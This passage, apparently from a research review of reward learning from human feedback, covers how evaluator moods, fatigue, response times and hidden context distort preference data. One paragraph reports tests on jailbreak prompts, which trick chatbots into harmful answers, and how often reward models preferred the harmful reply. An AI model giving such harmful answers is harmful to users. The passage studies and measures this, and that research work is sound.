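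| Key | being in the treasure zone after collecting the key | whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | being in the treasure zone, with a reward equal to the charge level | the charge, which grows with time in a charging zone |
| Lunar Lander | 50 steps on the landing pad, then taking off and hovering | the number of steps on the pad |

The researchers first tried simpler number sequences. In one of these, Dial, each step turns an invisible dial up or down and shows a number, and the reward is that number times the dial's position. The next table gives the mean squared errors on new trajectories for Key and Dial.

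| Network | Key, total | Key, per step | Dial, total | Dial, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, total from the last hidden state | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| LSTM, reward at every step | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| LSTM, reward at every step plus current input | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

In the Key task, the typical error in the predicted total (the square root of the figure in the table) falls from about 2.8 points without memory to about 0.6 with it. The first LSTM predicts totals best in this task, but its predicted rewards for single steps are hardly better than those of the network without memory. A model can therefore predict an evaluator's overall ratings well and still be wrong about which moments led to them.

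Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, giving each agent its position and the learned hidden state as input. An agent in the Key task needs the hidden state to decide whether to head for the key or the treasure, just as the kitchen robot had to remember the beep. Agents that received the true rewards but no hidden state performed poorly.

The third LSTM design produced the best agents. They performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and true hidden state, and did better than those agents on Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state may have been easier for an agent to use than the true one. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the third design earned about 200 points for hovering, while agents trained with the other two almost never hovered.

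In the Lunar Lander task, many training runs got stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers reported the reward-model errors for only the best five of ten. They had also changed the network to favour positive rewards because they knew that the task had no negative ones. In all five tasks, they knew that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state. A developer working with human evaluators wouldn't have this knowledge of the rewards or the hidden state.

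To imitate unreliable evaluators, the researchers swapped labels between trajectories. Except with the rewards in Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the third design did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. They did not run this test on Lunar Lander. The result is encouraging, but swapped labels are random errors, unlike ratings that sink steadily over a long session.

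All these labels came from formulas, called oracles. Each formula contained a hidden state of the kind the networks could learn, so the experiments show that a network can recover such a state when it exists, but provide no evidence that people have one. None of the five tasks includes a mood, although Early and colleagues prefer the psychological interpretation of the hidden state. They acknowledge that human labels would be scarcer and noisier, and that people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to give a precise total.

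### Moods that last from one question to the next

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019), Basu, Bıyık and colleagues had already proposed a state that persists between judgements. They observe that what people want from a robot changes with how others around it behave. For instance, a passenger in a self-driving car might normally want to arrive quickly, but prefer to keep further from other cars after one has cut in.

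Bıyık's later thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes the model as a set of reward functions, one for each mood, and parameters for the transitions between moods. The person is in one mood at a time, and the behaviour they saw in earlier trajectories affects which mood comes next. The algorithm learns the reward functions and transitions together from linked questions. The thesis adds a method for choosing the most informative questions and tests it on a driving example.

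This model is close to the GLM-HMM in which recent events change a mouse's chance of switching states. It can also represent irritation that carries over from one trajectory to the next, which the LSTM models can't do. But here too, moods depend on what the evaluator has seen, not on outside causes such as poor sleep.

The design also assumes that moods are separate, and someone has to choose how many there are. If preferences drift gradually, as some of the animal evidence suggests, a few fixed moods may describe them badly. An LSTM's hidden state consists of continuous values, so it can represent both gradual change and sudden switches, but those values aren't labelled with names such as "hurried" or "cautious".

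### Preference Transformer and human labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested history-dependent rewards on human comparisons. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, can look back at every earlier step directly, so their model doesn't carry an explicit hidden state forward. Its score for a clip σ with *H* steps is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t(\sigma)\,\hat r_t(\sigma_{1:t})$$

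The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step *t*, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. The weights add up to 1. The difference between two clips' scores goes into the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a clip shows a robot walking well for two steps and then falling, with rewards of 1, 1 and −2. With equal weights, the clip scores 0, and an evaluator would have a 0.5 probability of preferring it to another clip that scores 0. If the fall has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, the score is −1.4 and that probability drops to 0.20. Kim and colleagues introduced the weights because people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. In their trained model, the weights rose sharply when a robot turned towards its goal or flipped over.

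The researchers served as the evaluators, comparing between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots per task. They then trained agents on the resulting reward models. The tasks involved a four-legged "ant" in a maze, robots that hop or walk, and a robot arm that handles objects. The researchers also repeated the experiments with a *scripted teacher*, a program that always picks the clip with the higher total of the task's official rewards. The table shows average scores for each group of tasks. The arm's scores are success rates in percent, and for the other robots 0 represents random behaviour and 100 represents expert behaviour.

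| Task and source of labels | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze, scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking, scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer had the highest average score in all three groups, with a large advantage in the maze. Agents trained directly on the official rewards scored 58.8 there. The researchers also compared the trained agents' behaviour without knowing which reward model each had been trained with, and preferred the Preference Transformer's agents. The Preference Transformer also taught the hopping robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons, while a memoryless reward model failed.

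The gain may not come mainly from memory. The LSTM, which Kim and colleagues adapted from the third design of Early and colleagues, also has memory, but with human labels it beat the memoryless model by only 4 points in the maze and did 4 points worse with the robot arm. The Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in both the type of network and the weights, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

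Kim and colleagues also gave their agents only the visible state, unlike Early and colleagues. When they added some information about the past to the agents' input, the Preference Transformer's average in the maze fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect the cause was the training algorithm's settings, which suit agents without memory. Another possible cause is the task itself. In the five tasks of Early and colleagues, the right action often depended on something the agent couldn't see. That may not have been true in the maze, in which case the extra input would mostly have been a hindrance.

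### Feedback on steps of reasoning

For language models, the closest thing to a test of the PORMDP is a 2024 manuscript on *process supervision*, which Kausik and colleagues cite as anonymous work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step of a model's reasoning, and *outcome supervision* as feedback only on the final result. According to Kausik and colleagues, the anonymous work used human comparisons to train a reward model and then trained the language model on its scores, which fits their framework. They report none of the manuscript's results, and it is unclear whether it was ever published, so it can't count as evidence that a hidden evaluator state improves a language model.

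*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) tested process supervision in RLHF and found that rewarding individual steps improved accuracy on simple mathematics problems but unexpectedly reduced it on harder ones. The method of combining the step rewards into one score also made a large difference. So intermediate feedback doesn't always help, even when each step can be judged right or wrong. But in a proof, the relevant history is whether the earlier steps were correct, which has little to do with how the evaluator feels.

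### Does the memory belong to the evaluator or the task?

A reward model with memory can predict human judgements better than one without, whether or not it has learned anything about the evaluator's internal state. In the Timer task, for example, the labels are consistent with a treasure that changes from harmful to valuable at step 50. They are equally consistent with a treasure that never changes and an evaluator who dislikes it for 50 steps and then starts to like it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Any given trajectory gets the same label under both explanations, so no number of labels can show which is correct.

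The scripted teacher has no mood or memory and only adds up the rewards for single steps. Yet in the maze, the Preference Transformer beat the memoryless model by 24 points with scripted labels, compared with 29 points with human labels. Most of a gain of this size can therefore appear even when the source of the labels has no internal state. Kim and colleagues think that information about the past helped the Preference Transformer learn rewards that guide an agent better.

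The memory in this model probably represents the task rather than the evaluator's state. The hopping and walking tasks look like better evidence for a human factor, because the advantage over the memoryless model was 21 points with human labels and less than 1 with scripted ones. But about 18 of the 21 points come from one of the four data sets, where the memoryless model's results varied enormously between runs. The researchers also told evaluators to mark down a robot that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further. An unsteady landing is a fact about the robot, and three seconds is a short time for a mood to develop.

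In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learned history-dependent rewards without an evaluator. Their algorithm searches for conflicts, where the same move from the same position earned different rewards. It accounts for these conflicts with a hidden state, such as whether an office robot is carrying coffee. It starts with two hidden states and adds more until they account for every conflict. Many solutions can fit the same data, so Hyde and Santos choose the smallest. This preference for simplicity is sensible, but the smallest model that fits an evaluator's ratings might not describe the evaluator.

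Inspecting the network's hidden states doesn't show which distinctions between them affect the reward either. When Early and colleagues plotted the hidden states learned for the Key task, they found separate groups for having and not having the key, as they had hoped. But the network had also separated trajectories by which of two places the agent started from, which had no effect on the reward. The researchers knew this division was irrelevant because they had written the task. A researcher working with human ratings wouldn't have that knowledge and might mistake a similar division for a mood.

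The ambiguity remains for chatbots, even though their visible state contains the whole text. Readers may rate an explanation lower the second time it appears, either because the repetition annoys them or because the explanation tells them nothing new. A reward model that scores repeated explanations lower would fit the ratings in either case.

The difference between a rater's bias and a real feature of the task doesn't matter for predicting ratings, but it does matter for deciding what an AI system should aim for. Early and colleagues raise this question about the *peak-end rule*, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. An agent could learn to concentrate on those moments, or developers could try to remove the bias and reward behaviour that is good throughout. The researchers leave that choice to others, but a developer can't make it without knowing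 whether the model has learned a bias or a real feature, since the task may require a strong ending.

An experiment could separate some of the possibilities by adding the suspected missing facts to the visible state, such as whether the robot has the key or has flipped over. If memory then stops improving the predictions, it was probably supplying those facts. If it still helps, the evaluator's psychology becomes a more likely explanation, although another missing fact could be responsible.

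A stronger test would have evaluators rate the same trajectories twice, with the rigged quiz used to change their moods in between. The task's history would be identical both times, so a consistent change in the ratings would have to come from the evaluator.

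## Response times as evidence about the evaluator's decision process

To run that test, a developer would have to change people's moods and pay for every judgement twice. Recording how long an evaluator takes over each comparison is much cheaper. Psychologists have long used response times to study decisions, and several teams have recently used them to learn rewards. Most of them use the drift-diffusion model, which separates how strongly a person prefers one option from how cautiously they decide. Tiredness or a bad mood could plausibly change either.

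### How evidence builds up to a choice

Suppose the evaluator is again comparing the two answers about bread. According to the drift-diffusion model, they gather noisy evidence about which answer is better. The evidence starts at zero, and after *t* seconds of deliberation it is

$$E_t=mt+B_t$$

The *drift* $m$ is the strength of the evaluator's preference for the short answer, and $B_t$ is random noise with variance $t$. The evaluator picks the short answer if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at $a$, and the long one if it reaches a lower boundary at $-a$. A cautious evaluator has a high $a$ and needs more evidence before clicking. The recorded response time also includes *non-decision time*, the time spent taking in the options and pressing the button.

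The psychologist Roger Ratcliff published the drift-diffusion model in 1978, and researchers have since applied it to choices about food, money and advertisements. In later versions, the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time can vary from trial to trial, which helps explain why right and wrong answers often take different amounts of time. Most methods for learning rewards use a simpler version from 2007, the EZ-diffusion model, which keeps these quantities fixed.

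There is also neural evidence for accumulation. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp) as evidence that neural activity builds up to a threshold before a choice. This supports a family of models, including *race models*, in which each option has its own total and the first to reach its threshold wins. The recordings therefore make accumulation plausible without proving that the equation above is the right one.

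### The Bradley–Terry model as a special case

The model gives simple formulas for the probability of picking the short answer and for the mean decision time:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2am}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{a}{m}\tanh(am)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A strong preference therefore leads to quick, consistent choices. When $m$ is 0, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either answer and takes an average time of $a^2$, the longest average for that level of caution.

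If we code the choice *c* as +1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, its mean is $\tanh(am)$. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=\frac{m}{a}$$

We can also see this without the formulas. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is $m$ times the mean decision time. The evidence at that moment is always $a$ or $-a$, so its average is also $a$ times the mean choice. Setting these two averages equal gives the ratio.

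A developer who ignores response times has only the formula for *P*, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $2am$. A reward model fitted to choices alone therefore learns the evaluator's preference multiplied by twice their caution. This multiplier, $2a$, is the rationality coefficient introduced earlier.

### A hasty evaluator and a lukewarm one

Suppose an evaluator has a preference of 1 for the short answer. Their caution is also 1 in the morning, but it drops to 0.5 by the afternoon because they want to finish. The table compares these two conditions with a third, in which caution is 1 but the preference is only 0.5. The log-odds, defined as the natural logarithm of $P/(1-P)$, are the score difference a choice-only model would learn.

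| Evaluator | Picks short answer | Mean time (s) | Log-odds | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ($m=1$, $a=1$) | 88% | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| Hasty ($m=1$, $a=0.5$) | 73% | 0.23 | 1 | 2 |
| Lukewarm ($m=0.5$, $a=1$) | 73% | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 |

The choices of the hasty and the lukewarm evaluator look the same, but the lukewarm one takes four times as long. When the evaluator becomes hasty, a choice-only fit halves the inferred preference, while the time-based ratio doubles it. Their product corrects for both errors:

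$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=2am\times\frac{m}{a}=2m^2$$

The product is 2 for both the cautious and the hasty evaluator, which gives the correct preference of 1. It is 0.5 for the lukewarm one, which gives a preference of 0.5. Together, the two signals recover the preference as long as the evaluator's state stays constant over the repeated judgements being averaged. If half the judgements came from the morning and half from the afternoon, the same calculation would give 0.94.

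Dividing the log-odds by the ratio gives $2a^2$, so a developer could also track an evaluator's caution from one session to the next. Under the drift-diffusion model, a developer can therefore estimate a rationality coefficient using response times instead of questions with known scores.

However, this works only if the amount of noise stays the same. The formulas set it to 1 by convention, because doubling the noise has the same effect on choices and times as halving both the preference and the caution. If distraction doubled the noise for the cautious evaluator, the calculation would give a preference of 0.5. The developer would conclude that the evaluator cared less about the difference between the answers, when they were actually paying less attention.

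### Learning more from easy comparisons

Li and colleagues wanted an algorithm to find a person's favourite option using as little of that person's time as possible, not to correct for changes in caution. Choices alone contain little information when preferences are strong. If caution is 1, a person with a preference of 3 picks the better option 99.75% of the time, and a person with a preference of 4 picks it 99.97% of the time. A hundred choices would rarely distinguish these two people, but their mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25 seconds, so the second person is about 25% faster.

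The algorithm of Li and colleagues presents pairs of options in several rounds and drops the lowest-scoring options after each round. To score them, it divides the average choice for each pair by the average decision time, then fits a linear function of the options' features to these ratios. For a pair with a preference of 3 and a caution of 1, their formulas imply that an estimate from choices alone needs about 34 times as many judgements to be as precise as one that also uses decision times. With a preference of 0.5, it needs only about 1.2 times as many.

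The researchers tested the algorithm with data from three experiments in which people made simple choices. In one, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. In another, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they had an equal chance of getting either food in the chosen pair. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices and decision times, then used the fitted models to simulate feedback for the algorithm. In all three data sets, the algorithm made fewer mistakes in identifying the favourite option when it used decision times. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the tests did not measure how the algorithm performs when real people deviate from it.

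Li and colleagues also tried a score based on the product formula above, but it did not perform as consistently well as the simple ratio. However, each simulated person's caution was constant, so the product's main advantage could not affect the results.

The guarantees of Li and colleagues assume many judgements of the same pair, which developers rarely collect for chatbot answers. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to neural-network reward models trained on many different pairs. With a caution of 1, a simple way to do this is to adjust the estimated preference *r* for each pair to minimise the average of

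$$(c-r\hat t)^2$$

where $\hat t$ is a prediction of the mean decision time for that pair. But an error in $\hat t$ then directly distorts *r*. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the recorded time *t* and a rough first estimate of the preference, $\tilde r$, which can come from choices alone:

$$\big(c-(t-\hat t)\tilde r-r\hat t\big)^2$$

Suppose the true preference *r* is 1, so the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds, but the algorithm predicts a time of 0.9 seconds. The simple loss then gives an estimate of 0.85 for *r*. With the correction and a poor first estimate of 0.8 for *r*, the result is 0.97. The remaining error depends on the product of the initial errors in decision time and preference, so it is small if both are moderate.

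Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times reduces this to polynomial growth. In one experiment they drew 2,000 pairs, used a random neural network as the true reward, and varied the caution from 0.5 to 2.5. At the highest setting, the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with the simple time-based loss and 10.1 with the corrected one. The value lost by picking the worse option in new pairs was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with the simple loss and 0.309 with the corrected one. Most of the improvement in choosing between options therefore came from using response times at all, and the correction added little.

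They also used Pick-a-Pic, a data set of preferences between AI-generated images. Their method again did better than using choices alone, but they simulated both the choices and the response times, with an existing model's scores as the true preferences.

### Evaluators who differ in caution or taste

In the food experiment, the fitted caution ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5. With the same preference strength of 1, the least cautious person would choose the better option 81% of the time, taking 0.4 seconds on average, and the most cautious would choose it 99% of the time, taking 2.4 seconds. Pooling everyone's times could easily make quick people look like people with strong preferences.

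Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this by comparing times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those of one evaluator or one session. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. For two comparisons with score differences $s_1$ (faster) and $s_2$ (slower), the probability of the observed ranking is

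$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

Each score difference is the chosen option's score minus the other's. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison that has a difference of zero and always comes last. If the reward model gives the faster comparison a difference of 2 and the slower one 0.5, the probability is 0.46. If the differences are swapped, the probability falls to 0.14. For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

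This approach assumes only that faster choices within a group indicate stronger preferences, so it needs no particular model of decision making. In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, even though each group had a different speed. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, which shows that it came from the information in them. However, if an evaluator becomes hasty halfway through a group, the later judgements will look like strong preferences, so developers who worry about tiredness should keep the groups short.

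Other researchers use response times to account for differences in taste. Suppose 70% of evaluators slightly prefer the short answer (a preference of 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer the long one (−2). If everyone's caution is 1, the short answer wins 52% of comparisons, although the average preference of −0.25 favours the long answer. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) try to recover that average even if each anonymous evaluator contributes only one judgement.

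The method multiplies each choice, coded +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, then averages the results. A proof shows that only one smooth weighting function gives the correct average for every mix of preferences. In the example, the weight averages 1.08 for the first group and 2.07 for the second, which decides faster, and the weighted choices average −0.25, the correct value.

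Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards. It did as well as a version that was given the true boundary, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data. But their main results assume that all evaluators share one boundary, which the method estimates from how often very fast responses occur. This is a strong assumption given how much caution varied in the food experiment. If some evaluators click quickly because they are tired or careless, the method may count their quick clicks as signs of strong feeling and give their choices extra weight.

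*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tries to adapt to a new person without retraining, by giving a transformer a few examples of the person's choices and having it predict the next one. The paper proves that a simplified transformer, with one layer and linear attention, can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited examples of their choices.

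The reason is again that choices level off as preferences get stronger. Their transformer averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear conversion to turn the average into a preference. If one person has a preference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, their mean choice is 0.46. If another has a preference of 4, their mean choice is 0.96, only about twice as large. A linear conversion that is right for the first person would therefore put the second person's preference at 2.1 instead of 4. Sun and colleagues say that adding response times solves this, and they report improvements on synthetic data and on data sets of human decisions.

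Their theorem doesn't establish their further claim that such adaptation is impossible from choices alone, even for expressive transformers. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a preference of 4 from enough choices because its conversion isn't linear, and a larger transformer might learn to do the same. Still, adapting from a few recent examples could be useful for an evaluator whose state changes, since the examples could come from the last half hour.

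### Which tests used human data?

| Study | Source of the response times or other data in the tests |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Real times to fit a model of each person, then simulated times for the learning algorithm |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated times only |
| Kaufmann and colleagues (ResponseRank) | Simulated times; agreement between evaluators instead of times for language models, and simulated scores for control tasks |
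| Echenique and colleagues | Synthetic data and a data set of human choices about rewards |
| Sun and colleagues | Synthetic data and data sets of human decisions |

Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard data sets of preferences between chatbot answers don't include response times. They recommend that developers start recording them, which would take little effort. Until then, the case for using response times with chatbots depends on simulations and on other kinds of human choices.

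### Reading time, distraction and long answers

People in the snack experiment spent about 0.4 seconds on average doing things other than deciding, and Li and colleagues found that including this time made little difference to their results. For chatbot answers, reading could take up most of the recorded time, and reading time depends on the text. Suppose an evaluator has a preference of 1 and a caution of 1 for two pairs of answers, but needs 5 seconds to read one pair and 30 seconds to read the other. If the developer doesn't subtract the reading time, the ratio will be about five times as large for the shorter pair, and the reward model could learn a spurious link between length and strength of preference.

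Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text, and prove that small errors in estimating it have little effect on their method. A developer could predict reading time from the number of words, or use ResponseRank to compare only texts of similar length. An interface could also show the answers first and enable the buttons later. But people form preferences as they read, so no interface can completely separate reading from deciding.

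Distraction is another source of error, since an evaluator who answers the phone for a minute will seem to have found the comparison very hard. Li and colleagues name unreliable times from online workers as a limitation and suggest filtering them with eye tracking. Simple cutoffs also help. For the snack data, they removed responses under 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean. ResponseRank limits the damage from a phone call because it uses only the order of the times, so a one-minute delay has no more effect than any other time that ranks last. None of these measures would reliably catch an evaluator who keeps clicking at a normal pace without reading.

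A more basic objection is that judging two long answers differs from making a quick choice between two options. The drift-diffusion model in these studies assumes that evidence arrives at a constant average rate, but in a real answer, the decisive evidence may be a false claim in the last paragraph. An evaluator who spends three minutes checking that claim may end up strongly preferring the other answer, yet all the methods above would treat the slow response as a sign of a weak preference. Li and colleagues conjecture that response times remain useful under other models of choice, as long as choices become less informative when preferences are strong. Their conjecture may hold for choices between snacks, but when evaluators check facts, even the minimal assumption behind ResponseRank could fail.

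Developers could test this assumption by recording response times alongside ratings on a scale like Anthropic's eight-point one, then checking whether each evaluator gave stronger ratings when choosing quickly. They could do this separately for casual questions and for those that need checking.

### Internal states behind the decision

The evidence in a drift-diffusion model returns to zero before the next comparison. This decision variable lasts only seconds, so it lacks the persistence that Flavell and colleagues describe as typical of internal states. Longer-lasting states, like mood or arousal, may still change the model's parameters, such as the drift or the boundary.

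Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, combine the two timescales. They analysed data from a task in which people with and without major depression saw 200 cartoon faces and judged whether each had a short or a long mouth. In their model, people switch between an engaged state, where the drift depends on the rewards they have learned to expect, and a lapsed state, where the drift is zero and they guess. The people with depression were engaged less often and took longer to decide when engaged. Measures of brain activity were associated with how people decided in the engaged state but not in the lapsed one, which gives some independent support for the distinction.

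Bian and colleagues argue that choices alone often contain too little information to fit models with several strategies, and that adding response times helps. Unusually fast responses, for example, may indicate a lapse of attention. A developer could use a similar model to give less weight to comparisons that an evaluator probably made during such a lapse. But the cartoon task, like the moving-dots task, had a correct answer on every trial.

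Response times are much less helpful when an internal state changes the preference itself. The bias that Wiehler and colleagues found after a day of hard mental work is equivalent to adding a constant *k* to the drift, so the product formula would recover $m+k$ instead of $m$. If tiredness reversed an evaluator's preference, they would pick the other answer as consistently and quickly as they had picked the first, so response times would be no better than choices for detecting the change.

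## What varying evaluator states do to a preference dataset

Undetected changes of preference end up in the training data. Developers pool the judgements of many evaluators, some rested and some tired, and fit a single reward model to all of them. The reward model learns a mixture of the preferences people have in different states, and it can rank the worse of two answers higher even if rested evaluators strongly prefer the better one.

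### A weak majority against a strong minority

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is long and warns of a dangerous interaction, while the other is short and leaves it out. Rested evaluators notice the omission and value the long answer 10 points higher. Tired evaluators skim both and value the short answer 1 point higher. If 20% of the judgements come from rested evaluators and 80% from tired ones, the long answer is ahead on average:

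$$0.2\times 10+0.8\times(-1)=1.2$$

But evaluators click on an answer and don't report points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long answer's share of the clicks is

$$0.2\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}+0.8\times\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}\approx 0.415$$

A single reward model that fits this share scores the long answer 0.34 points below the short one, so training pushes the chatbot towards leaving out the warning.

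The ranking reverses because a click doesn't record how strongly an evaluator prefers an answer. Rested evaluators choose the long answer almost every time, and they would still choose it 95% of the time if they preferred it by 3 points instead of 10. That change would cut the long answer's average lead from 1.2 to −0.2, but its share of the clicks would fall only from 41.5% to 40.6%. The long answer leads on average once rested evaluators make more than 9% of the judgements, but the reward model ranks it higher only once they make about 32%.

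Even the average may not be the right target, since the developer presumably wants everyone's rested judgement.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the instructions they followed and the day of the week. Internal states also fit the definition. In the paper's main example, a company asks the users of a college-admissions chatbot which answers they prefer. Most come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students badly.

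In their model, an option *a* has a value *u*(*a*, *z*) that depends on the hidden context *z*. An evaluator in a given context always picks the option with the higher value, so the long answer about medicines would win exactly 20% of the time. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which is also the name of a voting rule:

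$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of judgements across all contexts that favour *a* over *b*. An option's Borda count is therefore its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

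When evaluators' states vary, the order in which a reward model ranks two answers can depend on whether a third is in the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains a breezy answer with a mistake, a correct and concise answer, and a correct but long one, and the breezy answer is the shortest. Tired evaluators make 60% of the judgements and prefer shorter answers, so they rank the breezy answer first and the long one last. Rested evaluators rank the concise answer first and the breezy one last. The breezy answer therefore beats each of the others 60% of the time. The concise answer beats the breezy one only 40% of the time but always beats the long one, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks it first. Without the long answer in the dataset, the reward model would rank the breezy one first.

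Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan et al. show that the reward model ranks options by their average value if the context shifts each option's value by an independent random amount, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. A mood that made all judgements equally erratic would meet this condition, but one that favoured short answers would not.

They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it receives. Numerical ratings contain the missing information, and ordinary regression on them converges to the average. However, when a developer switches from comparisons to ratings, moods that raise all ratings no longer cancel out.

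### Detecting that something is missing

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, every answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If *a* leads by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, evaluators prefer it 92% of the time. If *b* has a spread of 3 instead, the figure drops to 63%. For a single pair, a smaller lead with less spread would produce the same clicks, so the model has to combine many comparisons to tell the two apart.

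The spreads provide a measure of hidden context for the whole dataset, called *r*², which is the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. The researchers tested it on Anthropic data in which evaluators had picked the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. With a separate model for each half, *r*² was 0.89 and 0.77. It fell to 0.53 when they trained a single model on both halves without labels showing which was which.

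They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so an answer that some evaluators would strongly reject got a low score. They tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, preferred it for 32% without the cautious scoring and 13% with it. This version was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

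This method could show that evaluators' states matter even if nobody measured those states. But a low *r*² doesn't show whether the cause is tiredness, taste or unclear instructions. Cautious scoring would help with the medicine question if the model learned that rested evaluators rate the short answer very low. It could backfire if the model learned instead that they rate the long answer unusually high, because the bottom of the long answer's range would then reflect only the tired evaluators' opinion.

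### A bias from working conditions

Differences between rested and tired evaluators might balance out across a large workforce. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a case where they wouldn't, because working conditions push many evaluators in the same direction for a long time. The paper's main concern is strain from distressing material.

They put a state *s* into the Bradley–Terry model, so an answer's score depends on the evaluator's state as well as on the question and the answer. The reward model sees only the average over states. If a fraction *f* of the judgements come from people in a shifted state, and that state changes the probability of preferring one answer by δ, then

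$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the shift. In one of their illustrations, 20% of judgements shift by 0.15, so a pair that would have split evaluators evenly ends up at 0.53. The difference of 0.03 stays the same however many judgements the developer collects, even if the evaluators never influence one another.

Correlation between evaluators does separate damage. People who work for the same contractor share schedules, instructions and material, so their states may rise and fall together. A standard formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, estimates how much information this costs:

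$$D=1+(n-1)\rho,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{D}$$

*N* is the number of evaluators, *n* the size of each group that shares conditions, and ρ the correlation within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 20.9, so 1,000 evaluators who each make one judgement provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators. If the correlation is 0.2, that equivalent number falls to 25.

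The correlation doesn't change the expected shift of 0.03, but it makes the shift much harder to detect. With 1,000 independent evaluators, the standard error of an even split is about 0.016, so a shift of 0.03 would be just about detectable. With 48, the standard error is 0.072, and the shift would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

### From three percentage points to a changed chatbot

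To fit a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.50, the reward model has to raise the difference between the two scores by

$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 0.12$$

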